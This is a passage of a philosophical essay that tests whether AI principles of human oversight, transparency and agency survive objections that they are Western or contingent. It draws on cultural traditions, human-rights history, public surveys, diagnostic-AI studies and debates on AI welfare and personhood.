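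If it did not, they would disagree about who should hear the bad news first and who should make the final decision. On Fan's view, the family could hear the risks without Irene and decide together, while Gyekye and Abu Hanifa would protect her own choice much more. A baseline cannot be neutral between these views, but it could give Irene the right to the explanation and the review, and let her hand either to her children. Many families could then go on as they do now, because many old people would rather leave such things to a daughter. Fan could still object, because on his view the authority always belonged to the family, so Irene could not hand it over.

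In the table, "support" means that thinkers in the tradition can endorse the principle largely as it stands, "revision" means that they would change its content, and "conflict" means that part of the principle is incompatible with at least one serious position in the tradition.

| Tradition | Human oversight | Transparency | Human agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian | Support, also as moral education | Revision: manner matters. Conflict if the family may withhold the truth | Revision: roles come first. Conflict if the family has the last word |
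| African | Support | Revision: reasons go to all who must live with the decision | Revision: relational autonomy. Conflict if the community overrides the person |
| Buddhist | Support, weaker if machines became selfless | Support. Conflict if compassion excuses deception | Revision: less weight on preferences |
| Islamic | Support, as part of a trust | Support, with limits on surveillance | Revision: choice within a trust. Conflict over protecting adults from themselves |

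## The objection that the principles are Western

Thinkers in all four traditions can endorse some version of the three principles, but a government may still reject them as Western. This objection can mean at least three different things. Suppose the EU offers a West African country a loan for its hospitals if it adopts rules on human oversight, transparency and agency copied from the AI Act. Three members of its parliament, Ama, Kojo and Esi, speak against the bill that would adopt these rules.

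Ama argues that Western institutions wrote the rules and that a principle binds only the culture that produced it. If she is right, the rules do not bind her country, whatever they contain.

Kojo objects to the content of the principles and would not mind European authors if the rules fitted his constituents. He argues that the rules assume an individual who holds rights and decides for herself, whereas his constituents see themselves first as members of families and communities. He adds that people have no reason to accept a principle that depends on somebody else's idea of a person.

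Esi objects that the rules spread because rich states and companies have the power to insist on them, that those states and companies profit, and that it is wrong to bind people by rules they had no part in making. She could vote against the bill for these reasons even if she found every clause sensible.

### The anthropologists' warning

All three complaints go back at least to June 1947, when the American Anthropological Association sent its *Statement on Human Rights* to the UN commission drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The statement asks how the Declaration could apply to everyone and not just express the values of Western Europe and America. It argues that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures. It also argues that science has found no way to rank cultures, and that values are relative to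 the culture they come from, so a declaration based on one culture's morality is less applicable to humanity as a whole.

Much of the statement is about colonialism. Europeans and Americans had called other peoples backward, exploited them and denied them control of their own affairs in the name of a civilising mission. This was still happening in 1947, when European states ruled most of Africa.

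The philosophical argument is weaker. Even if nobody can rank cultures, it does not follow that everyone should respect them all. If all values are relative to a culture, so is respect for other cultures, and a conquering people that lacks this value has no reason to adopt it. The anthropologists also had to say what should happen when a government oppresses its citizens or attacks its neighbours, and they answered that people could appeal to underlying values in that government's own culture. This assumes that every culture contains such values, which is close to what the drafters of the Declaration believed.

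The Association has since changed its position, and in 1999 its members voted for a declaration in support of human rights. Its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) attributes the 1947 text to Melville Herskovits, writing in a personal capacity, although the published version names the Association's executive board. The 2020 statement abandons Ama's complaint by calling these rights inherent in human existence, but keeps Esi's by adding that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of them on another.

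The commission that received the warning was not purely Western either. In *The Promise of Human Rights*, Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired it, lists P. C. Chang of China as vice-chairman, Charles Malik of Lebanon as rapporteur, and Chile, Egypt, India and the Philippines among the members. But Chang and Malik both had doctorates from American universities, so it is hard to say which culture their ideas came from. Peoples under colonial rule also had no seats of their own, while Britain, France and Belgium did.

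### The Bangkok Declaration

In the spring of 1993 Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a world conference on human rights. The United Nations' *Bangkok Declaration* (1993), adopted at that meeting, reaffirmed the Universal Declaration, stressed that all human rights are universal and stated that no violation can be justified. It added that states must consider these rights "bearing in mind the significance of national and regional particularities". People often misremember the declaration as a rejection of universal rights.

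Many of the ministers' other demands were about power. They opposed interfering in countries' internal affairs and attaching human rights conditions to development aid. They also called for a more democratic UN, with more representation of developing countries in its human rights centre. Esi could quote these demands against the hospital loan.

The philosopher James Nickel explains in *Human Rights* (2020) that defenders of "Asian values" wanted to give less weight to some human rights, particularly fundamental freedoms and democratic participation, but not to abolish them all. They also wanted Western governments to stop criticising them. At the world conference in Vienna in June 1993, countries including Singapore, Malaysia, China and Iran asked for more allowance for cultural and economic differences, which Western representatives tended to see as an excuse for repression. The United Nations'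 *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), the conference's final text, kept the reference to national and regional particularities but gave every state a duty to protect all human rights, whatever its political, economic or cultural system.

### Sen and Donnelly

The Indian economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, replied that no set of values distinguishes Asians from everyone else. He divided the modern idea of freedom into two claims: that freedom is important and that everyone should have it equally. Aristotle defended freedom but excluded women and slaves, and Kautilya, an Indian minister of the same century, protected the freedom of the upper classes but accepted slavery. The Indian emperor Ashoka, in the third century BC, went further than either, demanding tolerance for all, including the tribal peoples of the forests. Around 1591, while the Inquisition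 was active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that nobody should be interfered with because of religion. People who call freedom Western are therefore often comparing modern Europe with ancient Asia.

Someone could object that Sen chose convenient examples, since Asian literature also contains plenty of praise for obedience. Sen acknowledges that praise and points out that Plato and Augustine praised order too. He only needs to show that arguments for freedom exist in Asian traditions, not that they dominate.

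The American political scientist Jack Donnelly also defended universal rights, but he rejected the search for ancient roots. Ashoka's tolerance was a ruler's duty, and a subject he treated badly had no rights to claim against him. Donnelly said the same of medieval Europe. In his view, human rights are a modern response to the dangers of modern states and markets. Western countries faced those dangers first and so developed the response first, but that does not make it part of an ancient Western culture.

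Sen and Donnelly disagree about history, but either account would weaken Ama's objection. Sen argues that the ideas behind the rules have roots in many cultures. Donnelly argues that they have ancient roots in none, and that what matters is whether a country faces the same danger. Donnelly's account fits AI better, because no ancient tradition addressed name-matching software, and officials in Hyderabad can misuse it as easily as officials in Vienna.

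### What a principle's origin can tell us

Even if the West had invented all three principles, their origin would not determine whether they are valid. In the 1850s Britain began to choose civil servants by competitive examination, and reformers pointed to China's long experience with the method. Its Chinese origin was no reason to reject it if it chose better officials than family connections did. Sen took a similar view of political freedom in an essay published by Rediff in 1998. He was happy to praise the West's part in developing the idea, but denied that this made it a quintessentially Western value.

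Ama's description is also only partly accurate. It fits the EU's 2019 guidelines. According to DataEthics, the expert group framed them from the start as a distinctively European agenda, meant to support a European AI industry and emphasize individual autonomy and dignity. But it does not fit China's 2021 norms on human control or the UNESCO Recommendation, which 193 states adopted.

The origin of the principles still matters because it can suggest what their writers may have missed. IT for Change's *Imagining the AI We Want* complains that most AI guidelines come from small, privileged groups of experts in rich countries, with little or no input from the people affected. Such groups may overlook problems they don't have. For example, a rule that lets a hospital give notice by text message works where every adult has a phone, but not where a woman shares one with her husband and doesn't want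 him to know about her appointment. This is a reason for Ama to read the bill closely and amend it, but not to reject it without reading it.

### Whether the principles need an individual

Many people who want global rules for AI respond to cultural differences by appealing to human rights, since nearly every government has accepted them. Pak-Hang Wong argues in *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020) that this response is incomplete. Human rights theorists have long discussed cultural pluralism, but those who applied their work to AI mostly left that discussion out. Wong thinks they need to consider culture both to justify their approach and to make it work outside the West.

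Coeckelbergh (2025), a philosopher of technology, agrees in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*. He notes that people who put the community first may not consider individual rights important at all. Appeals to human dignity do not settle the matter either, because writers have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

Coeckelbergh prefers ethical pluralism, which he takes from earlier work on information technology by Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro. It is meant to avoid both a relativism that leaves no basis for criticising other cultures and a universalism that imposes one culture's values on the rest. Pluralists expect people to share some core values but interpret them differently, and they rely on continuing dialogue to find out which values are shared. This is a sensible way to draft rules, but it gives little guidance when the dialogue ends in disagreement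 and a hospital has to decide what to tell a patient.

Coeckelbergh also doubts that such a dialogue can succeed amid nationalism and war. As a fallback, he suggests that states could agree on a few rules because all would be worse off without any, though in Rawls's terms such an agreement, based on self-interest, would be only a truce.

Kojo's complaint is easier to judge one principle at a time. Of the three principles, transparency depends least on the idea of an individual with rights. A label on a fake video informs everyone who sees it, and a test report sent to a regulator can protect a whole population. An explanation usually goes to one person, but the law could let her family or village council receive it too if she agrees.

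Human oversight consists mainly of duties for companies and officials. An inspector can check a sample of a hospital's automated decisions without believing in individual rights. Oversight does involve the individual when a patient demands a review of her own case. But the practical reason for allowing this is that she may know something the software missed, and that reason does not depend on any theory of the person.

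Kojo's case is strongest on human agency. People who think of autonomy as relational can accept much of this principle, and nearly everyone can oppose a chatbot that tricks people. But a baseline that gives the patient the final say when she and her family disagree, as in Irene's case, favors one view of autonomy over another.

One can defend that choice without assuming that individuals matter more than families. A patient who hands the decision to her family can take it back if they treat her badly, which she could not do if the family held the right from the start. Kojo could reply that her power to overrule her family changes the relationship even if she never uses it. That is true, and it is a real drawback of protecting her.

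The contrast between an individualist West and a communal East is also too simple. Miranda Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, notes that the Universal Declaration mentions everyone's "duties to the community", while the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call for respect for human privacy, dignity, freedom and rights. She adds that China falls far short of these principles in its use of surveillance against minorities.

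Another approach is to leave culture aside and look at results. *A preliminary consequential evaluation of the roles of cultures in human rights* argues that even if popular readings of Confucianism and Ubuntu are correct, rights are better justified by their consequences than by the culture they come from. Kojo could compare a hospital where patients can ask a doctor to check the software's diagnosis with one where they cannot, and see which corrects more mistakes. But he would still have to decide how to weigh those mistakes against quarrels in families and the doctors' time, and his constituents' values matter to that decision.

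### Who made the rules

Esi's complaint survives these replies. She does not claim that the rules are wrong, so no argument that they are right can answer her.

The best-known evidence for her side is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN expert advisory body. The body found that 118 countries had taken part in none of the seven non-UN AI initiatives it examined: the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's Convention, statements from the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and the declarations of the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits.

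| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The seven countries that had taken part in all seven initiatives are the members of the G7, and no other country could have done so because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The count leaves out UNESCO's Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions, which all members could help to shape, so it exaggerates how far poorer countries were excluded from AI governance as a whole. But it does show who had influence over texts that later shaped binding law, as the OECD's definition of an AI system did.

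*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) explains such patterns through colonial history. It uses "coloniality" for relations of power that outlast colonial rule, and describes the states and companies that set the rules as a "metropole" surrounded by a weaker periphery. In 2019, for example, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a G20 declaration on data flows, because they felt it did not represent their interests. Mohamed and his co-authors also worry that poorer countries will copy guidelines that don't suit them, and that countries that regulate first will gain a lasting advantage.

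A sound rule can still favour the countries and companies that wrote it. Suppose testing and documenting a diagnostic tool to European standards costs 200,000 euros. A multinational that earns 50 million euros a year from its tool would hardly notice the expense. A start-up in Esi's country that earns 400,000 euros a year would spend half its annual revenue, and the hospitals might end up buying all their software abroad.

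One of the examples in *Decolonial AI* can also support a shared minimum. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its campaign tools in elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. They say it planned to use the tools later in American and British elections, but its best-known American campaign was in 2016, before the Kenyan election. Still, if weak laws helped to attract the company, stronger ones would have protected Nigerians and Kenyans. "Ethics dumping", the practice of moving harmful or unethical work to countries with fewer safeguards, is easier when there is no shared minimum.

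Esi's premise that the West profits from the spread of the principles is only partly true. European companies that already comply may gain, but many American companies profit from avoiding the principles and would rather have fewer rules. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, told Gabbott that the real race is between American technology companies, and that the supposed need to stay ahead of China serves to justify moving too fast. China also exports rules, and Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, apply their criticism to it as well as to the EU and the United States. So Esi's complaint is really about powerful states and companies, wherever they are.

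Gwagwa and Mollema object that countries lose options when others impose laws and technologies on them, even unintentionally. They do not think Western values are wrong in themselves. They also describe a "hermeneutical injustice", in which rule-makers do not treat people's own ways of understanding the world as legitimate knowledge. For example, they quote African scholars who fear that chatbots with female personas could bring new expectations of how women should behave, a risk that a committee in Brussels might never consider. Gwagwa and Mollema want states to agree on which benefits and harms matter, and on common procedures and essential standards.

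But if Esi defeats the bill and nothing replaces it, a patient misdiagnosed by imported software still has no right to have a doctor check the diagnosis. As Sen said of the debate about Asian values, the people whose rights are in question are Asians, and the West's guilt does not weaken their claims. Esi's argument therefore supports changing who writes the rules, not leaving patients without them. Her parliament could refuse the loan's conditions and pass its own version of the bill. Internationally, poorer states would need money to send experts to negotiations, an equal vote on amendments, and a fixed date for reopening the text. The UN's new Dialogue on AI is open to every state, but that helps little without such money, as Zambia pointed out when it abstained in the November 2026 vote.

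### What surveys can show

Kojo's claim about how his constituents see themselves is partly factual, and surveys can test such claims. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that an average of 80% of people across 32 countries (85% in Britain) agree that products and services should have to disclose their use of AI. The average was 79% a year earlier, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025). These results make it hard to argue that only a few Western intellectuals want transparency.

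An average can hide large differences between countries, though. If 24 countries were at 90% and eight at 50%, the average would still be 80%. Ipsos also recruits most participants online, so its samples in poorer countries tend to be more urban, educated and wealthy than the population. Many of the people it misses may have no settled opinion about AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, but only 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and agreeing that companies should disclose more requires nothing of them.

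Ipsos (2026) found that AI products made 65% of North Americans nervous and 29% excited, whereas in Asia and the Pacific 52% were nervous and 64% excited. Someone could also cite this result to argue that the principles reflect Western anxiety, and that rules restraining AI might suit worried Americans better than hopeful Indonesians. But people can be excited about a medicine and still want to know what is in it, and about half of those in Asia and the Pacific were nervous too.

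There is less evidence on human control. A survey that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned in 28 countries at the end of 2020 found that about six in ten people opposed autonomous weapons. India was the clearest exception, with more people in favour than against. But the question was about weapons, and someone who wants a soldier to decide whether to kill may not mind software deciding on a loan.

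Trust in governments varies more clearly. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. The average is 54%, and the figure for the United States is 31%. Someone can trust the government in general and still want to appeal when it makes a mistake, so an Indonesian minister who argued from this figure that his citizens are content to leave oversight to the state would be reading too much into it. Most people who answered have probably never lost a benefit because of a software error, and in countries where it is risky to criticise the government, some people will give the safe answer.

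Surveys cannot show that a principle is morally valid. Majorities have supported slavery and opposed votes for women. If 80% of Kojo's constituents thought that hospitals need not tell patients about AI, a patient in the other 20% would still have a claim to know. Surveys are useful, though, for checking whether a politician is describing his people's views accurately. If a minister says that nobody in his country cares about disclosure, but most people there tell pollsters that they do, he should have to explain the discrepancy.

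### Culture as an excuse

*Cultural Differences as Excuses* describes two ways people can use culture to avoid an ethical demand. They can say that their culture lacks the relevant value, such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting value, such as the belief that state intervention is good. A health ministry that did not want to explain its software's decisions could use either, saying that its people have never expected explanations from doctors or that explanations would undermine their respect for doctors. Surveys and interviews can test the first claim. The second may be true and still be a poor excuse, because people can respect doctors and also want to know why one has refused to treat them.

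Governments use culture as an excuse for violating some rights more than others. The Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) observes that governments accused of arbitrary killing, slavery or genocide rarely admit it, and when they do, they rarely try to justify it by their culture. Culture plays a larger role in disputes about other rights, though even these disputes are often about priorities. The right to have a person review a software decision is one of these disputed rights, so negotiators should expect governments to use culture as an excuse.

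Governments sometimes appeal to culture when their argument is about sovereignty. Li (2004), in *Asian Values and the Universality of Human Rights*, quotes a 1991 Chinese white paper stating that human rights fall "by and large within the sovereignty of each state". This is a claim about who may criticise a state. A government could make it whatever its citizens believed, so it does not show that they want less protection.

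Shortly before the ministers met in Bangkok in 1993, about 110 organisations from Asia and the Pacific met there and wrote their own text. The *Bangkok NGO Declaration on Human Rights* (1993) supported cultural pluralism but insisted that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that violate universal human rights, including women's rights. The two groups, both Asian, thus gave different accounts of what Asian cultures allow. The ministers could say that they represented whole states, though not all of them had won a free election, while the activists, whom nobody had elected, could say that they worked with the people whose rights were at stake.

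Nobody can speak for a whole culture, because its members disagree. Religious leaders, scholars and elders know its traditions well, but many of them benefit from the existing order. Still, appeals to culture are not always excuses. Māori groups in New Zealand, for example, use their culture to demand more from the state when they ask for control over data about their people. An appeal to tradition is more suspicious when the people making it benefit and others are harmed. A health ministry that cites tradition to withhold explanations saves itself work, but its patients suffer from the mistakes.

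Negotiators can therefore respond to a cultural objection without first deciding who represents the culture. They can ask the government what it offers instead, and whether the people affected may criticise the arrangement without punishment. If Kojo's country wanted village councils to review hospital decisions, it could show how many mistakes the councils had corrected and whether women and minorities could bring cases to them. A ministry that says its people prefer to leave such matters to officials should at least be able to publish how many people complained and what happened next.

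## The objection that the principles are contingent

Principles shared across cultures can still be tied to a particular period. People who call the three principles contingent, meaning that they could have been different, may be making any of three claims, each of which can be true while the other two are false. The first is that the principles grew out of particular scandals and laws, and that other events would have produced other principles. The second is that they suit AI systems whose mistakes people can catch, and that better systems would make them obsolete. The third is that they put people first, which would be hard to justify if animals or some AI systems matter too.

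### Scandals, databases and guidelines

The principle of human agency comes mostly from medicine. In 1947 the American judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg for experiments on prisoners listed ten conditions for research on people. The first required voluntary consent, and another let the subject stop the experiment. In 1972 the press revealed that US government doctors had left about 400 Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for forty years, to see how the disease progressed. The commission that Congress set up in response made respect for persons a principle of research. In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published four principles for medicine: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. A group led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed the same four for AI in 2018 and added "explicability". Floridi also sat on the EU's expert group, whose 2019 guidelines include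 autonomy and explicability.

Oversight and transparency also come from data protection law. A 1978 French law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and let people learn and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them. A 1995 EU directive spread a similar rule to other countries, and Article 22 of the GDPR later replaced that rule.

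AI ethics could have developed from other fields. Since 1972, German employers have needed the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before they introduce technology that monitors staff. If AI ethics had grown out of labour law, its third principle might have been collective bargaining. An ethics based on aviation might instead have made investigating every serious failure the main duty. An air accident investigator in Telangana would have asked how many other people Samagra Vedika had misidentified, but might never have thought of giving Bismillah Bee a hearing. So the historical claim is largely true, at least about the wording and emphasis of the principles.

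### Whether a history can discredit a belief

Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, uses "genealogical anxiety" for the worry that a belief's origins will undermine it. One of her examples is the ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. The serious worry here is that whatever led people to believe the gods look human had no tendency to produce true beliefs. Concluding from the remark that the gods don't look human would be the genetic fallacy.

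Srinivasan thinks the most promising way to make the objection precise is to say that people know something only if their way of forming the belief could not easily have misled them. Suppose a European official believes that people should be able to contest automated decisions. If she had grown up elsewhere, she might have believed the opposite, so perhaps she doesn't know it. But she will answer that she didn't simply absorb the belief, because she thought about cases like the one in Alabama. To insist that her belief came from her upbringing, the critic has to assume that her reflection was worthless, which is what he was trying to show. His argument also casts doubt on his own theory of knowledge, because whether people accept that theory depends on their background too. Srinivasan observes that they are much more likely to accept it if they recently studied philosophy at Oxford.

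If the official is right, she still has to believe that she was lucky to grow up where people got this question right, and that negotiators from some other places were less lucky. That belief would be awkward to raise with them.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes a more ambitious argument from origins, conditional on evolutionary psychology that she admits is speculative. Her premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For example, ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, which helps to explain why people nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. She argues against realism, the view that some things are good or right independently of all our attitudes, including those we would hold after reflection. A realist has to explain how natural selection relates to these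 independent truths. If they are unrelated, most of our values are probably wrong. If natural selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truths, the realist is making a scientific claim, and it is a worse explanation than the simpler one that these values helped people to survive and reproduce.

This argument does little to support a minister who wants to abolish human review, because evolution shaped his liking for a cheap and efficient state as much as it shaped Bee's wish for a hearing. Street thinks people still have reasons to act, but that these depend on their attitudes, perhaps on those they would hold after thorough reflection. The minister could therefore be mistaken about his own reasons. Her argument does weaken the case for a universal baseline, because on her view a society that had deeply different values and kept them after reflection would have no reason to listen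 to Bee. An overlapping consensus avoids this problem because it relies on the reasons each party already has.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty accepted that his values were contingent and thought this did no harm. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989) he described the "liberal ironist", who believes that cruelty is the worst thing people do, knows of no argument that would prove it to someone with a different outlook, and opposes cruelty anyway. He later argued that sad stories had done more for human rights than philosophical theories. On this account, a newspaper article about a widow who lost her rice builds more support for human oversight than a theory of the person does. That is probably true for most readers, but a finance minister who has read the article and still wants to cut the reviewers' jobs to save money needs a different argument.

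The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought Rorty had conceded too much. He argued that people need to be ironic about their convictions only if they think those convictions should rest on something outside history, and he saw no reason to think they should. He also called some genealogies, or accounts of how values arose, "vindicatory" because they strengthen the values they explain. A rough test is whether people can learn how they came to hold a value and still hold it.

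Learning about the men in Alabama gives anyone more reason to insist on consent. The history of the 2019 guidelines is less flattering. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the EU's expert group, wrote afterwards that he had helped to draft a list of "red lines", which included lethal autonomous weapons. The group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, asked him to remove the phrase "non-negotiable", and industry representatives then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. This shows that the softer wording suited industry, but it is not evidence against human oversight, which stayed in the text. Srinivasan thinks such histories can be useful even when they refute nothing, because they can show what effects an idea has in the world.

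### A system that diagnoses better than doctors

The claim about technology is harder to answer because evidence for it keeps growing. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of medical experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), most medical AI examines all of a patient's data at once, whereas MAI-DxO chooses questions, orders tests, and revises its assessment as results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard simulated cases. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

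The measured gap in accuracy between the AI system and doctors depends on the rules of the test. Mikhail (2025), in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, reported an earlier claim that the system was four times as accurate as doctors. But *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the preprint behind that claim, barred the doctors from looking anything up. When doctors can use references, the ratio falls to 2.3. The doctors also worked alone, whereas in practice a generalist can refer a difficult case to a specialist.

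Even so, a gap of this size is awkward for human oversight. Suppose a doctor checks the system's answers on 100 of the hardest cases, and the system gets 83 right and 17 wrong. If she can solve 36% of any group of cases, she could correct about 6 of the 17 errors, but she would also reach a wrong diagnosis in about 53 of the 83 cases that the system got right. As the error formula for human review predicts, she would have to defer to the system in at least 47 of those 53 disagreements to avoid making the results worse, and she can't tell which they are.

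The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) leaves a good deal untested. None of its patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure false alarms. Another language model stood in for the patient's file, answering questions and making up plausible results for tests that the original case did not mention. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary language model ordered a brain scan, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis for $795 by asking about hand sanitiser, which the simulated patient admitted drinking, though a real patient might have lied.

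Simulations built from published cases also provide little evidence about unusual failures, such as a laboratory that mislabels a blood sample or a software update that goes wrong overnight. The simulations did not involve consent or accountability, because no patient had to accept a treatment and nobody had to answer for a death. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who examine the same patients independently.

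A correct diagnosis can also be hard to check. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes tests of 21 general-purpose models during 2025. The models gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did badly at listing the other conditions a doctor should consider. An overseer needs that list to see what the model has ruled out. Newer models may well produce better lists, which would remove this difficulty.

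### What would still justify oversight

If the hospital study showed that AI diagnoses real patients better than doctors do, the case for having a doctor approve each diagnosis would be weak, and in some fields insisting on it would probably be wrong. Several other reasons for oversight would remain, but they require different kinds of oversight.

An AI system that reads scans in 500 hospitals repeats its mistakes in all of them, so it can harm far more patients than one doctor could. If each hospital does 200 scans a day and a faulty update raises the error rate from 1% to 5% for three days, the system makes 12,000 extra mistakes. Somebody has to be able to notice the problem and restore the old version. Another AI system might detect it sooner than any person, but people would still have to decide what counts as a failure and which system to trust when two of them disagree.

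A high score on diagnosis also doesn't show whether a system pursues the right aim. A hospital could set it to save money, or its makers could have trained it badly without realising. A more capable system can do more damage with the wrong aim, so this reason for oversight gets stronger as systems improve.

Medical decisions also depend on what patients value. In 1981 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 37 healthy volunteers to imagine having cancer of the larynx. Surgery offered a longer life but would take away their normal voice, while radiation would spare it. About one in five chose radiation. Better diagnosis can't settle that choice for a patient. An AI adviser could explain the choice well enough that she wouldn't need a human expert, but she would still need the final say.

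The need for accountability justifies less human oversight than people tend to assume. New Zealand compensates patients for injuries from medical treatment without having to find anyone at fault, and a country could compensate people injured by AI in the same way. Victims would be paid without a human having to review every decision. But compensation would not prevent further injuries, so someone would still need the power to change or withdraw the system.

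The wish to be heard by a person might also fade if people who have grown up with AI come to feel that it listens just as well. Fewer people would then use a right to human review on request, so the right would not need to be amended.

### Whether people must come first

All these grounds assume that only human interests are at stake. Coeckelbergh calls this anthropocentrism, the belief that human beings are the most ethically significant entities in the universe. He complains that no major framework for AI ethics deals systematically with ecological justice or other species. UNESCO's Recommendation lists flourishing ecosystems among its values, but he regards this as lip service. He also notes that the AI Act hardly mentions the environment.

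An AI system might control the feed, light and temperature in a shed of 30,000 chickens, while the farmer understands the system, can override it, and makes his own business decisions. This satisfies all three principles even if the birds grow so fast that many of them can't walk. The principles are therefore incomplete, but a state can add rules on animal welfare to them. People can also speak for animals and rivers. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, with two guardians to act for it, one nominated by Māori tribes and the other by the government.

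Coeckelbergh also calls anthropocentric ethics a form of imperialism. That charge is unfair against a treaty that covers what people are owed and does not address anyone else, though it would be fair against one declaring that only people matter.

He sets aside whether AI systems themselves could have moral status. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own. There is no agreed test for this. As a small precaution, Anthropic has since August 2025 allowed some of its models to end abusive conversations.

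If such a system existed, stopping or retraining it would affect its interests, and inspecting its inner workings would raise a question of privacy. Much human oversight could still be justified. Airlines test their pilots for alcohol and hospitals supervise surgeons, even though the interests of pilots and surgeons matter. Pausing a system and restarting it with its memory intact might not harm it. Convenience would not be enough to justify deleting it or training it through something like pain.

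The principle of human agency would be harder to adapt. If AI systems had interests, they might also have a claim to some say in decisions that affect them. But if each copy of an AI system had a vote, a company could make a million copies just before an election. That is a reason to be slow to give AI systems political power, and it holds whether or not human beings are superior.

Pope Leo XIV rejects such rights. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He has a good point, because if the system that recommended a care home for Irene were a legal person, her insurer could tell her to sue the system, which owns nothing. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an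 open letter against the idea, partly because they feared it would shift liability away from manufacturers.

But legal personhood and moral status are separate. A company is a legal person even though it feels nothing, and a dog can suffer without being a legal person. If there were good evidence that an AI system could suffer, a state could forbid cruelty to it and still hold its maker liable for whatever it did. Leo's warning is therefore a strong argument against making AI systems legal persons and a much weaker one against protecting them. Many Catholics would add that human beings have a special dignity because God made them in his image, but governments that don't share this belief could not accept it as the basis of a treaty.

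### Basic and derived principles

People hold a basic principle for its own sake and a derived one because, as things stand, it serves something else. A speed limit exists to prevent deaths, and there would be little reason to keep it if cars could not crash. Perhaps agency is basic, and oversight and transparency are only means to it. If so, better technology could make both unnecessary, and a baseline would need to protect only agency permanently.

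This view is fairly plausible. An explanation is valuable mostly for what people can do with it, and patients with cancer of the larynx need information mainly to make decisions. Even the lonely man with the chatbot friend seems to have lost a choice.

The case of a newborn baby in intensive care is a serious problem for the proposal. Software controls her ventilator, and her parents want a nurse who can notice a fault and take over by hand. The baby has no aims yet, so this oversight protects her life and has little to do with her agency. Appealing to the agency she will have later doesn't solve the problem, because a man in the last weeks of dementia needs a working ventilator as much as she does.

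The proposal also has a political drawback. Confucian, African, Buddhist and Islamic thinkers disagree more about agency than about human oversight. A Muslim official who expects to answer to God, or a Confucian daughter who values her own moral education, does not support oversight as a means to autonomy. A treaty that declared agency the foundation of everything else would imply that they support oversight for the wrong reason.

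Oversight and transparency do look like means, but they serve several ends, including safety, agency and the control of powerful organisations. This makes them harder to replace than a speed limit, which serves fewer. A government that wants to drop one of them has to show that something else serves all these ends. A lower error rate is not enough, because it serves only safety.

### Firm and open to revision

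Even a means to several ends can become outdated. Coeckelbergh, following the American philosopher John Dewey, sees ethics as an experimental process that is never finished. A non-negotiable principle can still be revised, because revising a rule is different from trading it away. If a government stops requiring doctors to check X-rays because trials show that more patients survive without the check, it has found a better way to protect patients, but if it does so to pay for a motorway, it has traded the rule away.

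A constitution can protect a rule by making it hard to amend or by forbidding amendment altogether. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, and only 27 have succeeded. Germany's parliament has amended the constitution of 1949 more than 60 times, by two-thirds majorities in both chambers, but Article 79(3) bars any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity or the foundations of the democratic state. Germans had learned that a large majority is not always a safeguard, because in 1933 more than two-thirds of the deputies who voted, under heavy intimidation, gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament.

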